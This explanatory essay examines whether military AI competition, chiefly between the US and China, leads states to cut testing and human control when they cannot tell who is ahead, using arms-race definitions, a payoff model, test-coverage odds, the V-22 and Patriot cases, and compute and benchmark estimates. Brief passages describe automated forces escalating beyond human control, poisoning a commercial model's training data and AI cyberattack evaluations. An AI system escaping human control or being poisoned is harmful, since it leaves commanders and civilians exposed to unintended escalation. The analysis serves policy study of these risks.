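# Military AI arms races: do states neglect safety when they cannot tell who is ahead?

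## What counts as an arms race in military AI, and what is safety in it?

A military AI arms race is a competition in which rival states build artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, each driven by what the other is doing or might be doing. The phrase spread after 2015, when prominent AI and robotics researchers published an open letter against starting one. Today writers apply it mostly to the United States and China. Much of the worry concerns safety. The argument is that neither government can tell how its own systems compare with the other's, and both fear going to war with the weaker ones, so each skimps on testing, reliability and human control to field new systems sooner. Both then end up with forces more prone to accidents than either wanted. This argument is hard to assess, partly because people mean different things by "arms race", by "safety" and by not knowing who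 is ahead.

### Military AI and how it fails

AI is not a weapon in the way that a missile or a tank is. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, likened it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology with uses in every branch of an armed force. (Paul Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons.) Armed forces use AI to sift intelligence, to help commanders decide, to plan maintenance and to support cyber operations. The programmes in the US Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) include the Maven Smart System, which supports command decisions across the services, and GenAI.mil, which gives the whole department access to commercial AI models. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

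Autonomous weapons need the least human involvement. Once someone has switched them on, they select and attack targets with no further human action. Some of these weapons are decades old. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that some air and missile defences have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, because incoming missiles leave people too little time to react.

Most current military AI rests on machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Such a program can do well in the laboratory and fail badly once conditions change. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, stressed how few examples exist of some events armed forces most need to recognise, such as a nuclear attack. An enemy will also try to deceive the system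 or tamper with it. Older automation has had accidents too. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries fired on their own side.

A system can follow its programming exactly and still do something its commander would never have wanted. A soldier can make sense of an order to defend a border without starting a war, but CNAS judged in 2021 that no machine could. Language models can now interpret such an order, though it is unclear whether they would follow it reliably in a crisis. Scharre illustrates the value of human judgement with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a new satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, checked with the ground radars, which showed nothing, and reported a false alarm.

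Speed is a further hazard. In financial markets, trading programs that react to one another within milliseconds have produced "flash crashes", and exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. War has no regulator that can call such a halt, and Scharre fears a "flash war", in which two sides' automated forces escalate before anyone can step in.

Safety here means whatever lowers the chance that a military AI system causes unintended harm, including testing, reliability, security against tampering, and human control. The term does not cover whether the harm a weapon does on purpose is lawful or right. Safety also differs from what worries generals most, which is whether their systems are inferior to a rival's. A force can have the best drones in the world and still be unable to trust them because they fail too often. Safety and quality do overlap, since a weapon that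 breaks down in combat is a poor weapon, and much of the disagreement about racing and safety depends on how large that overlap is.

### Is there an arms race?

The strictest well-known definition of an arms race comes from the political scientist Michael Wallace. His *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) defines it as abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more states. Normal growth, by this definition, is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. The states must also be roughly comparable in strength and have closely entangled foreign and defence policies, and the pressure of their rivalry, rather than domestic politics, must drive the growth.

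To measure this, Wallace multiplied the two sides' smoothed growth rates before a dispute. Two rates of 12 percent give 144, while rates of 23 and 1 percent, which have the same sum, give only 23, so a high score requires both sides to arm quickly at the same time. Of the 28 disputes that followed such a race, 23 escalated to war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races at the very least give early warning of war. The figures don't show how much the arming causes the fighting and how much states arm because they already expect to fight.

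Scharre applied this definition to AI and found that the United States and China arguably met the conditions on comparable strength and entangled policies, but not the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated US military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a defence budget of over $700 billion. This share is not quite Wallace's test, which uses a growth rate, but it limits how much AI can contribute to growth. Even a doubling of AI spending in a single year would have added only 0.7 of a percentage point to the budget's growth.

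The Department of War has since requested $1,450 billion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, compared with $1,009 billion in 2026 and $862 billion in 2025. Before inflation, that is a rise of 44 percent for 2027, after one of 17 percent for 2026, and both are well inside Wallace's abnormal range. The request includes $58.5 billion, or 4 percent of the total, for AI and for the network that connects the services' command systems. Another $54 billion would go to autonomous and remotely operated systems, which include drones with a human at the controls. AI does not account for the abnormal growth, since even if all of the $58.5 billion were new money, it would contribute less than 6 of the 44 percentage points.

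Congress may never approve most of that AI money. Some $46 billion of it is for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned computing centres, which the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) places in a separate $350 billion package. The administration meant to pass this package through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion* reports that on 5 December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that this route was probably closed but insisted that the administration could reach its total by other means. Without the Arsenal, at most $12.5 billion remains, around 1 percent of the regular budget request. That is close to the 2020 share, although the two counts differ in what they cover.

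The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would rescue nearly $69 billion of the package by moving it into the regular budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, compared with $53.6 billion in the administration's package. Its total of $1,073 billion is 25 percent above the regular budget for 2026 but only 6 percent above everything the department received that year, including one-off money, so whether this is abnormal growth depends on the baseline. The bill leaves out military construction, so the like-for-like increases would be somewhat higher. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the sum the largest annual discretionary defence budget in US history in real terms, and says it is just 3.22 percent of national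 output, well below the Cold War average.

Under Wallace's definition, Scharre's conclusion that AI does not drive abnormal growth in military spending still holds. A US budget also gives only one of the two growth rates that Wallace multiplied. But the conclusion is less secure than it was in 2021, because US defence spending as a whole may be growing at an abnormal rate, and AI's share would be nearly six times what Scharre reported if Congress funded the Arsenal.

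Some scholars, unlike Wallace, set no numerical threshold. In a broader sense, an arms race is a competition in which rival states build up or improve their forces in response to one another, faster than they otherwise would. A technology race is an arms race to master a new capability first, rather than to build more of an existing weapon. The contest in military AI looks much more like a technology race than like the battleship competition between Britain and Germany before 1914. The Department of War justifies the Arsenal by the need "to win the AI arms race". A stated motive helps show whether one state is responding to another, but it is weaker evidence than a growth rate because officials who want money have good reason to invoke a rival.

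In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object to the word "race" on other grounds. They argue that competition in AI, unlike a race, has no finish line, and that speeding up does not reliably widen a lead because knowledge spreads. For example, four months after the American company OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips, where the advantage depends on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. Their argument is a good one against the hope of winning once and for all, but it does not show that the competition is unreal, since the nuclear arms race had no finish line either.

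### The security dilemma

Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind, even if no one wants a war. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, raised the AI version in 2016 when he asked how the United States should respond if competitors turn to machines that decide faster, even if they decide badly. Germany similarly worked on chemical weapons in the First World War because it feared what France was developing. The weapons increased suffering on both sides without giving either a great military advantage.

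Calling a military buildup an arms race does not by itself mean that the buildup is a mistake. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, pointed out that making a rival less secure can be useful, for instance by deterring an attack. The harm comes from the rival's reaction, and arming is sometimes sensible even though the rival will arm as well.

The security dilemma is the better description for judging the argument about safety, because it does not depend on budgets. A state that drops half its tests saves money, and one that lets a machine decide when to fire may spend almost nothing extra. Either choice could make a rival feel pressed to do the same, but neither would show up as abnormal growth in military spending. The absence of an arms race in Wallace's sense is therefore no evidence that states are not neglecting safety.

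Talk of a race may itself worsen the dilemma. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that in military AI "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" (systems that do not quite do what people want). A rival who hears this has some reason to hurry. Scharre, too, advises governments to stop announcing an AI arms race. Both works argue from the logic of the dilemma rather than from a documented case in which words alone changed a rival's behaviour.

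### When is too little safety too little?

Armed forces accept accidents as part of their work, so a weapon's riskiness does not by itself show that a state has neglected safety. A state under-invests in safety when it chooses less than it and its rival would jointly choose if each could be sure the other would keep to the agreed level.

Two equally capable states each field a military AI system, and one of them wins. Each state can be careful, which makes its system safe 90 percent of the time, or rush, which makes it safe 70 percent of the time. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, that one wins. If the winner's system is unsafe, it causes a disaster. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 0.2, and a disaster at 0.

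If both states are careful, each wins half the time and loses half the time. That is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if all goes well, which happens 90 percent of the time, so each state's expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If both rush, all goes well only 70 percent of the time, and the payoff falls to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If only one rushes, it is sure to win and gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.70, while the careful state is sure to lose to a rushed system and gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

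| A state's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **It is careful** | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| **It rushes** | 0.70 | 0.42 |

A state does better by rushing whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, rushing yields 0.70 instead of 0.54, and if the rival rushes, it yields 0.42 instead of 0.14. So both states rush and get 0.42 each when they could have had 0.54, and the chance of disaster rises from 10 percent to 30. The under-investment is the gap between the level of safety they choose and the level they would have agreed on. It excludes the remaining 10 percent risk because the two states would have accepted that risk together. This definition considers only the rivals' interests, and people in other countries who would suffer in a disaster could reasonably want more safety.

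The result depends on the numbers. If the two states are less hostile, so that a rival's safe victory is worth 0.6, mutual care brings each of them 0.72, while rushing alone still brings 0.70. Neither then gains by abandoning care, so mutual care can last as long as each trusts the other to keep to it. If that trust fails, both go back to rushing, because a state that expects its rival to rush gets 0.56 by rushing too and 0.42 by taking care. Mutual care can last only if a rival's safe victory is worth at least about 0.56.

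The assumption that the side that rushes always wins matters just as much. Armed forces want weapons that work, and a rushed system may well fail against a careful one. With the original payoffs, a state gains by rushing against a careful rival only if its rushed system would win more than about 69 percent of the time. The prediction that states will neglect safety therefore depends, among other things, on haste giving an advantage of roughly that size.

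### Three ways of not knowing who is ahead

Both states in this game know everything relevant to their choice, including that they are equally strong, what haste achieves and how likely a disaster is, yet they still choose too little safety. Rivalry is therefore enough to make them neglect safety in this game. Blaming uncertainty adds the claim that states would take more care if they knew where they stood, which can mean at least three things.

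A government may not know how capable its rival is. If it knew it was far enough ahead to win whatever either side did, it would be careful, since 0.9 is better than 0.7. If it knew the two sides were level, it would rush, as in the table. If it knew it was hopelessly behind, its own care would make no difference to the result. If it cannot tell these cases apart, it has to make one choice for all of them, which may be more or less careful than the one it would have made with full knowledge.

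A government may instead know how strong both sides are but not whether a lead will bring victory. This kind of uncertainty tends to favour caution. Suppose the government thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a rushed system always beats a careful one, and a two-in-three chance that rushing makes no difference and each side is equally likely to win. It then puts the rushed system's chance of winning at 67 percent. This is just below the tipping point, so against a careful rival the government does better to be careful too.

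A government may also be certain and wrong. If it believes the race is level when it has an unbeatable lead, it rushes needlessly and gets 0.70 instead of the 0.90 it would have got by being careful. American fears of a Soviet "missile gap" in the late 1950s rested on an error in the same direction. If a government instead believes it has a commanding lead when it does not, it is more careful than it would otherwise be, and gets 0.14 if its rival rushes.

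The remedy differs from case to case. Better intelligence can reveal a rival's strength, and it may correct a false belief if the government is willing to listen. It cannot show whether a lead wins wars. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armed forces never really know what will work until they fight.

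## Does the fear of fielding second-rate systems make armed forces less careful?

An armed force that does not know what will work until it fights may face an enemy with better weapons if it adopts a new technology too late, or rely on weapons that are not ready for its defence if it adopts one too early. Germany moved too early in the Second World War, when it shifted money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. In their 2021 CNAS paper, Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz base their argument about safety on the tension between these two risks.

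### How fear could shorten testing

Armed forces want to stay ahead of their rivals, or at least keep up, so they pursue any technology that might help them fight. They are also used to accidents. Horowitz and Scharre argue that safety tends to come second when more of it would mean falling behind. Machine learning makes the decision harder, because officials cannot easily tell from good trial results how much more testing a system needs. If they believe a rival is about to field a similar system, they have a reason to stop testing early. The rival's officials can reason the same way, and each side becomes more afraid of falling behind when it sees the other hurry. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "race to the bottom" on safety.

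The process depends on what officials believe about the rival, so it can start even if the rival has no plan to hurry. That is why not knowing who is ahead matters. The pressure is greatest just before and during a war, when a late weapon can get soldiers killed, as a faulty one can.

The evidence is mostly analogy. Makers of self-driving cars and airliner autopilots appear to have taken more risks to beat competitors to market. Neither example involves an armed force cutting short its testing of an AI system because of a rival.

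The claim that armed forces tolerate accidents has firmer support. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* reports that accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 US service members between 2006 and 2020. Accidents of all kinds caused nearly 32 percent of deaths in the US forces in those years, and 16 percent of deaths among those serving in Afghanistan. Scharre calls this business as usual. But the figures cover all kinds of accident, and most of the deaths happened inside the United States. They show that armed forces accept a good deal of risk, but not that they knowingly field unsafe weapons.

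### Why commanders also want weapons that work

A weapon that keeps failing may lose to a plainer one that works, so the fear of defeat is also a reason to test. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article about AI and nuclear weapons, Horowitz argues that armed forces want systems that work well, and that a system with serious safety flaws does not. Leaders also want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates, so they have good reason not to leave that decision to a machine. In the US armed forces, one of the main obstacles to adopting AI in critical systems is the fear that nobody can fully validate it, so the fear of falling behind does not always override concerns about safety.

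Procurement bodies have their own interest in reliability, and they sometimes give up some performance to get it. Scharre points out that equipment built to military specifications is often sturdier than its commercial counterpart, even when this makes it heavier or its controls more awkward.

Armed forces can also be too cautious. Early in the American Civil War, breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, but leading Union generals distrusted them and kept their soldiers on muzzle-loaders, which probably made the army less effective. Horowitz calls this a "trust gap", the middle stage of a cycle in which people first expect too much of a new technology, then too little, and with experience judge it about right. He thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm leads armed forces to deploy a system that still has serious reliability problems. He also expects nuclear-armed states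 to take fewer risks with AI the surer they are that they could still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Uncertainty may prolong the enthusiastic stage. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that policymakers who lack good information may overestimate AI weapons to avoid the risk of investing too little in them. Like Horowitz's cycle, this is a plausible account of how officials think, but Horowitz says there is hardly any evidence yet on how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems.

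### Which failures get through

The wish for reliable weapons can prevent a failure only if somebody notices it in time and has a reason to fix it. Testers are much more likely to notice a failure that occurs often. Suppose they run a system 100 times, or only 30 times because they are in a hurry. If each run has the same independent chance *p* of failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

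| How often the system fails | Chance that 100 runs reveal it | Chance that 30 runs reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 uses | over 99% | 96% |
| Once in 50 uses | 87% | 45% |
| Once in 1,000 uses | 10% | 3% |
| Only against a live enemy | 0% | 0% |

Shortening the test makes little difference for frequent failures, because even the short test nearly always reveals them. It matters most for failures that occur about once in 50 uses, where the chance of discovery falls by almost half. Failures that occur once in 1,000 uses mostly escape both tests, yet a force that used the system 100,000 times would experience about 100 of them. Good testers find more failures than these odds imply by choosing conditions in which they expect trouble, so dropping the difficult tests does more harm than dropping the same number of easy ones.

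The problem in the bottom row of the table is the hardest to fix. Carmakers can try out a self-driving car on public roads, but armed forces cannot rehearse what an enemy will do, as Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained in Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018). Testing in only one place can even mislead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose makers train it on many landscapes but check it only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment fits it more closely to Europe, and it may then do badly in the tropics, even though its training included tropical scenes. The best test data become available in wartime, but that is also when the pressure to skip tests is strongest. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an armed force could test a system well for a conflict like the one in Ukraine, but should expect systems designed in peacetime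 to do worse in war.

Sometimes people know about a fault and don't fix it. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't think crews would run the system for that long. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the case in *Machine Failing* (2024) to argue that many military accidents stem from how armed forces buy software. Contractors usually work through a fixed sequence of specification, design, building and testing, and users are consulted near the end, when changes are expensive. An Army psychologist recalled an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings,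 which the Army fielded anyway because it had already spent the money.

Ding's work also casts doubt on the assumption that developing systems faster makes them less safe. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, US forces used software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that releases early versions and revises them with users. Ding concludes that this way of working can reduce the risk of accidents. If so, some of the time a traditional programme takes does not improve safety, and a rival's progress could push an armed force towards a method that is both quicker and safer.

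Armed forces also have less reason to prevent failures that mainly hurt civilians, allies or a rival than failures that lose battles. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, which Ding attributes partly to weak contact between the software's developers and the sailors who used it. The passengers had no influence on how the Navy bought its software. An accidental war would hurt the state that owned the faulty system too, but that state has little reason to count its rival's losses, so it will still tend to spend less on prevention than the two states would choose together.

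### The V-22 and the F-35

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its two rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. A rotor that descends too fast at low forward speed can sink into air it has churned up and lose lift, a condition called vortex ring state. On the V-22, one rotor can lose lift while the other keeps it, and the aircraft then rolls sharply and dives. An Osprey crashed this way in Arizona in April 2000, killing 19 marines.

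The developers had planned to test the aircraft's handling in 103 conditions. To save money and time, they cut the plan to 49 and then flew only 33, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter from the auditors of the US Congress to the defence secretary. The 16 conditions they dropped from the shorter plan involved heavy loads at low speeds. The original 103 covered the aircraft's handling in general, including vortex ring state, though Scharre describes them all as tests of that hazard.

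The manufacturers, Bell and Boeing, disputed that the cuts had contributed to the crash. Paul Lewis reported in Flight International that programme officials thought the original plan had tried to cover every contingency and that it was sensible to revise it as data came in. Investigators blamed pilot error because the aircraft had been descending far faster than the manual's low-speed limit of 800 feet per minute. But the Navy's own evaluators found that the manual did not warn pilots clearly enough because the testing of fast descents was incomplete. The flight simulator did not reproduce the loss of control either. The missing test flights would probably have led to a better warning, though nobody can know whether they would have saved the marines.

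Vortex ring state was a rare problem that gave pilots little or no warning. The Pentagon's director of operational testing thought pilots were more likely to stray into it when they had a lot to deal with, for instance under enemy fire. Tests could therefore easily miss it, even though it killed the military's own people. GAO also found that managers had reason to postpone difficult tests and say little about the results, because a failed test could make a programme less attractive and put its funding at risk. The V-22's programme manager later admitted that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. An armed force can want reliable weapons while its programme managers have stronger reasons to stay on schedule.

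Other officials did push for reliability. According to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the director of operational testing had warned that the V-22 needed to be more reliable before it was ready for the fleet, although the Navy and Marine Corps considered it suitable. The defence secretary postponed full production in December 2000. By then a second V-22 had crashed in an unrelated accident, bringing the year's deaths to 23.

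GAO identified cost and schedule pressures but did not mention a rival. The V-22 therefore shows that armed forces can fail to get the reliable weapons they want even without an arms race, but not that rivalry makes such failures more common. A rival might make them more likely by giving managers a tighter deadline, or less likely by giving commanders a stronger reason to insist on an aircraft that works.

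A slow programme can still skip steps. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief buyer, called that decision "acquisition malpractice". An armed force that is years behind private companies in adopting AI could likewise field a system before it is ready.

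### When faster machines push people out

Better testing would not remove the pressure to decide faster. Robert Work had that pressure in mind when he asked about rivals whose machines decide quickly but badly, while American machines still only help people to decide. Scharre thinks people and machines together make the best decisions, but they cannot be as fast as machines alone.

Suppose that in a duel a machine takes one second to pick a target and is right 90 percent of the time. If a person checks its choice, accuracy rises to 99 percent, but the decision takes ten seconds. A side that leaves the decision to the machine shoots first and wins about 90 percent of its duels against a side that checks. If the other side then stops checking too, the odds are even again, but both sides now pick the wrong target one time in ten instead of one time in a hundred.

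Every machine in this example works as designed and could pass a fair test, but the two sides lose human control, and with it the ability to limit or end a war. An autonomous system out of radio contact cannot receive an order to stop. Slow messages have caused this problem before. In an example from the CNAS paper, armies fought the Battle of New Orleans in the War of 1812 after negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

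Work's dilemma arises only where seconds decide the outcome, as they do in missile defence and often in cyber operations. Elsewhere, distance still slows attacks. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that missiles might take 20 minutes to reach their targets and that a ground invasion would need at least days. He expects it to take decades for machines to run battles on a large scale, mainly because armed forces are slow to change how they fight. If so, rapid progress in AI may not shorten that time by much. Faster machines can also give people more time to decide. Horowitz notes that if software detects a missile launch sooner, leaders have longer to consider whether the alarm is false.

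Where armed forces keep a human check, it may be weaker than it looks. On a modern battlefield people see most things through screens, so the person who approves a strike often depends on the same machines that proposed it. Breaking Defense illustrates Danzig's point with the Patriot accidents of 2003. A battery's computer misidentified a British jet as a hostile target, the crew did not overrule it in time, and both airmen died. The US Army then ordered its batteries out of automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched the mode back on, and an American pilot died. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from three case studies that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. An armed force under pressure to speed up could therefore keep a person in the process and still lose most of the protection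 that person was meant to provide.

### Does superiority make a state safer?

In *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018), Danzig questioned the pursuit of technological superiority itself. The United States seeks superiority partly to deter attack, but deterrence does not prevent accidents, because it works only on people who are considering an attack. New military technology also spreads to other states, where Danzig expects safety standards to be lower and less well funded. As more states acquire complex new systems, those systems will interact more often in ways that nobody planned. Danzig therefore expects success in the pursuit of superiority to raise the risk of losing control.

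If this is right, a state that avoids second-rate systems may still suffer from a rival's unreliable ones. Danzig accepted the reasons for seeking superiority, though, and admitted that nobody can reliably estimate its risks, so a government cannot use his argument to decide how much superiority to give up for safety. It can still use the argument to choose questions to ask before starting a programme. When Jason Matheny was head of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, he asked staff whether they would regret developing a technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it.

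Danzig still treats safety and superiority as separate goals that can conflict. Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that neglecting safety makes a state militarily weaker. They focus on risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone has to act. They say that AI companies and their allies use the idea of a race with China to justify looser thresholds, and that the resulting systems make mistakes in war and can be tampered with by enemies, for instance by planting false examples in a commercial model's training data.

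Khlaaf and West contrast this with the Cold War, when American engineers set explicit limits despite the competition with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Today, the strictest of four standard levels for safety-critical equipment allows at most one failure per 10,000 times the equipment is called on to work. Testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show this with 95 percent confidence by trials alone. Engineers therefore also analyse how each part could fail and set out the evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and West argue that general tests of an AI model's abilities cannot replace this work, just as no aviation authority certifies vehicles in general.

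This contrast is too simple, because Starr's strict limit was for nuclear power stations and did not prevent serious accidents in the arms race of the same period. The United States accidentally dropped two nuclear bombs on North Carolina, though neither detonated, and one of its tests in the Pacific exposed more than 600 people to fallout.

The argument about tampering is stronger. The table of test results was based on the assumption that failures happen at random, but an enemy looks for ways to cause them. An enemy that learns how to trigger a failure that would otherwise occur once in 1,000 uses can make the system fail every time. A government that ignores such a flaw to keep up with its rival may give the rival an advantage, so it has reason to fix the flaw whatever the rival does. This incentive protects civilians much less, because a government can accept harm to them without losing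 a battle.

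## Why is it hard to tell who is ahead in military AI?

Officials who fear fielding second-rate systems have to guess what their rival has. With nuclear weapons, they could often check the guess against physical evidence. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft soon collected radioactive traces of it on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts this with AI, where cheap, capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American observers.

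### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can look for the silos, launchers and submarines that missiles need. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) tracks the construction of three new Chinese silo fields and the arrival of new types of missile. Software leaves no such trace, and an army can copy a program onto one drone or ten thousand, then improve them all overnight with an update. Satellites can count the drones, but a drone that needs a pilot may look just like one that finds its own targets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives this difficulty as one reason why two governments may reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

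Analysts usually compare AI models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standardized tests. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Five days after the release, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published results from testing Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known software flaws, the best American models exploited about 20 to gain full control of the target, while Kimi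 K3 did not gain full control with any of them.

A cyberattack test is closer to war than a web design test is, but the target in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was still easy. The network had no active defenders, whereas an enemy would watch the attack and respond. The attacker also faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through.

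Such comparisons also miss unreleased models. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, but it did not release the model until March 2023. That seven-month delay is about as long as the gap analysts now measure between American and Chinese models. Governments may not know their own strength either. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers.

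Companies, rather than governments, built more than 90 percent of the notable frontier models of 2025, and they have become more secretive. Fudan University reports that developers' average score on a disclosure index fell from 58 to 40. A company's model adds to its country's military strength only after the armed forces get access to it and adapt it. It may also strengthen a rival country. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which would let anyone run it, including the US armed forces.

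Counts of research also give conflicting answers. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the United States leads China by 50 to 30 in notable models but trails it in publications. Neither figure measures how many military units have a working system. An armed force still has to buy the technology, train people to use it and change how it fights. A country that is eight months behind in research could easily be the first to deploy a system if its armed forces adopt new technology faster.

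### Reasons to hide and reasons to boast

States gain by concealing some strengths. A secret way into a rival's network stops working once the rival finds and closes it. Other strengths, such as weapons meant to deter, are useful only if the rival knows about them. A government may therefore exaggerate what it has, as the Soviet Union did about its missiles in the late 1950s. It also has reason to hide its weaknesses, so rivals can't tell whether its silence conceals a strength or a weakness.

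In September 2025, Chinese forces paraded drones in Beijing that could fly into battle beside fighter jets without a pilot, according to The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*. A parade is poor evidence of strength if a weak state can easily stage one too. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that the drones are ready for combat. If there is a 90 percent chance that China would parade them when they are ready and an 80 percent chance that it would when they are not, the parade should raise the observer's estimate only from 50 to 53 percent.

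Each side knows some of its own secrets but few of the other's. Rendall and colleagues warn that both could therefore go to war expecting to win. One side might not even know that the other had already broken into its systems.

### Measuring computing capacity

Computing capacity is the easiest part of AI to measure from outside, because data centres are large buildings that give off a lot of heat. The research group Epoch AI has used satellite images to study one of China's largest, a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Its analysts counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much electricity the site could use. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives the capacity of four buildings as 286 megawatts by this method. Independent estimates based on the backup generators and the electrical substation were 230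 and 304 megawatts respectively. The analysts then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

The analysts also used small details to judge when each building began operating. In March 2026, Building 4 had a crane over it and no water vapour above its cooling towers, so they concluded that it was not yet running at full capacity. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that by August the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

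A whole country is much harder to measure than one site. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about eight times the capacity of Horinger. Chinese organisations also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that puts the computing power available to China in 2026 at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including 1 million rented abroad. On that estimate, any satellite survey of China would miss more than a fifth of its computing power.

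Cooling towers also don't show who is using the chips or why. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless providers have to identify their customers. More computing power does not bring a proportionate lead in models, either. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much capacity for training AI as China, but that Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes this partly to Chinese developers training their models on the output of stronger ones. The US advantage in computing power may matter even less on the battlefield, since a drone can recognise vehicles using a small model on a single chip.

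### Measuring the gap between models

Analysts often express the gap as a lag, the time since the leading country's models reached the level of the other country's best current model. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. The tests DeepSeek chose to report implied a lag of only two months. CAISI fixed its tests in advance and included some that were not public, whose answers developers were less likely to have trained on. Its figure is more credible than DeepSeek's, though Chinese officials may doubt a US government measurement.

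The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. These are some of CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 and the strongest American model in the comparison:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
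| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

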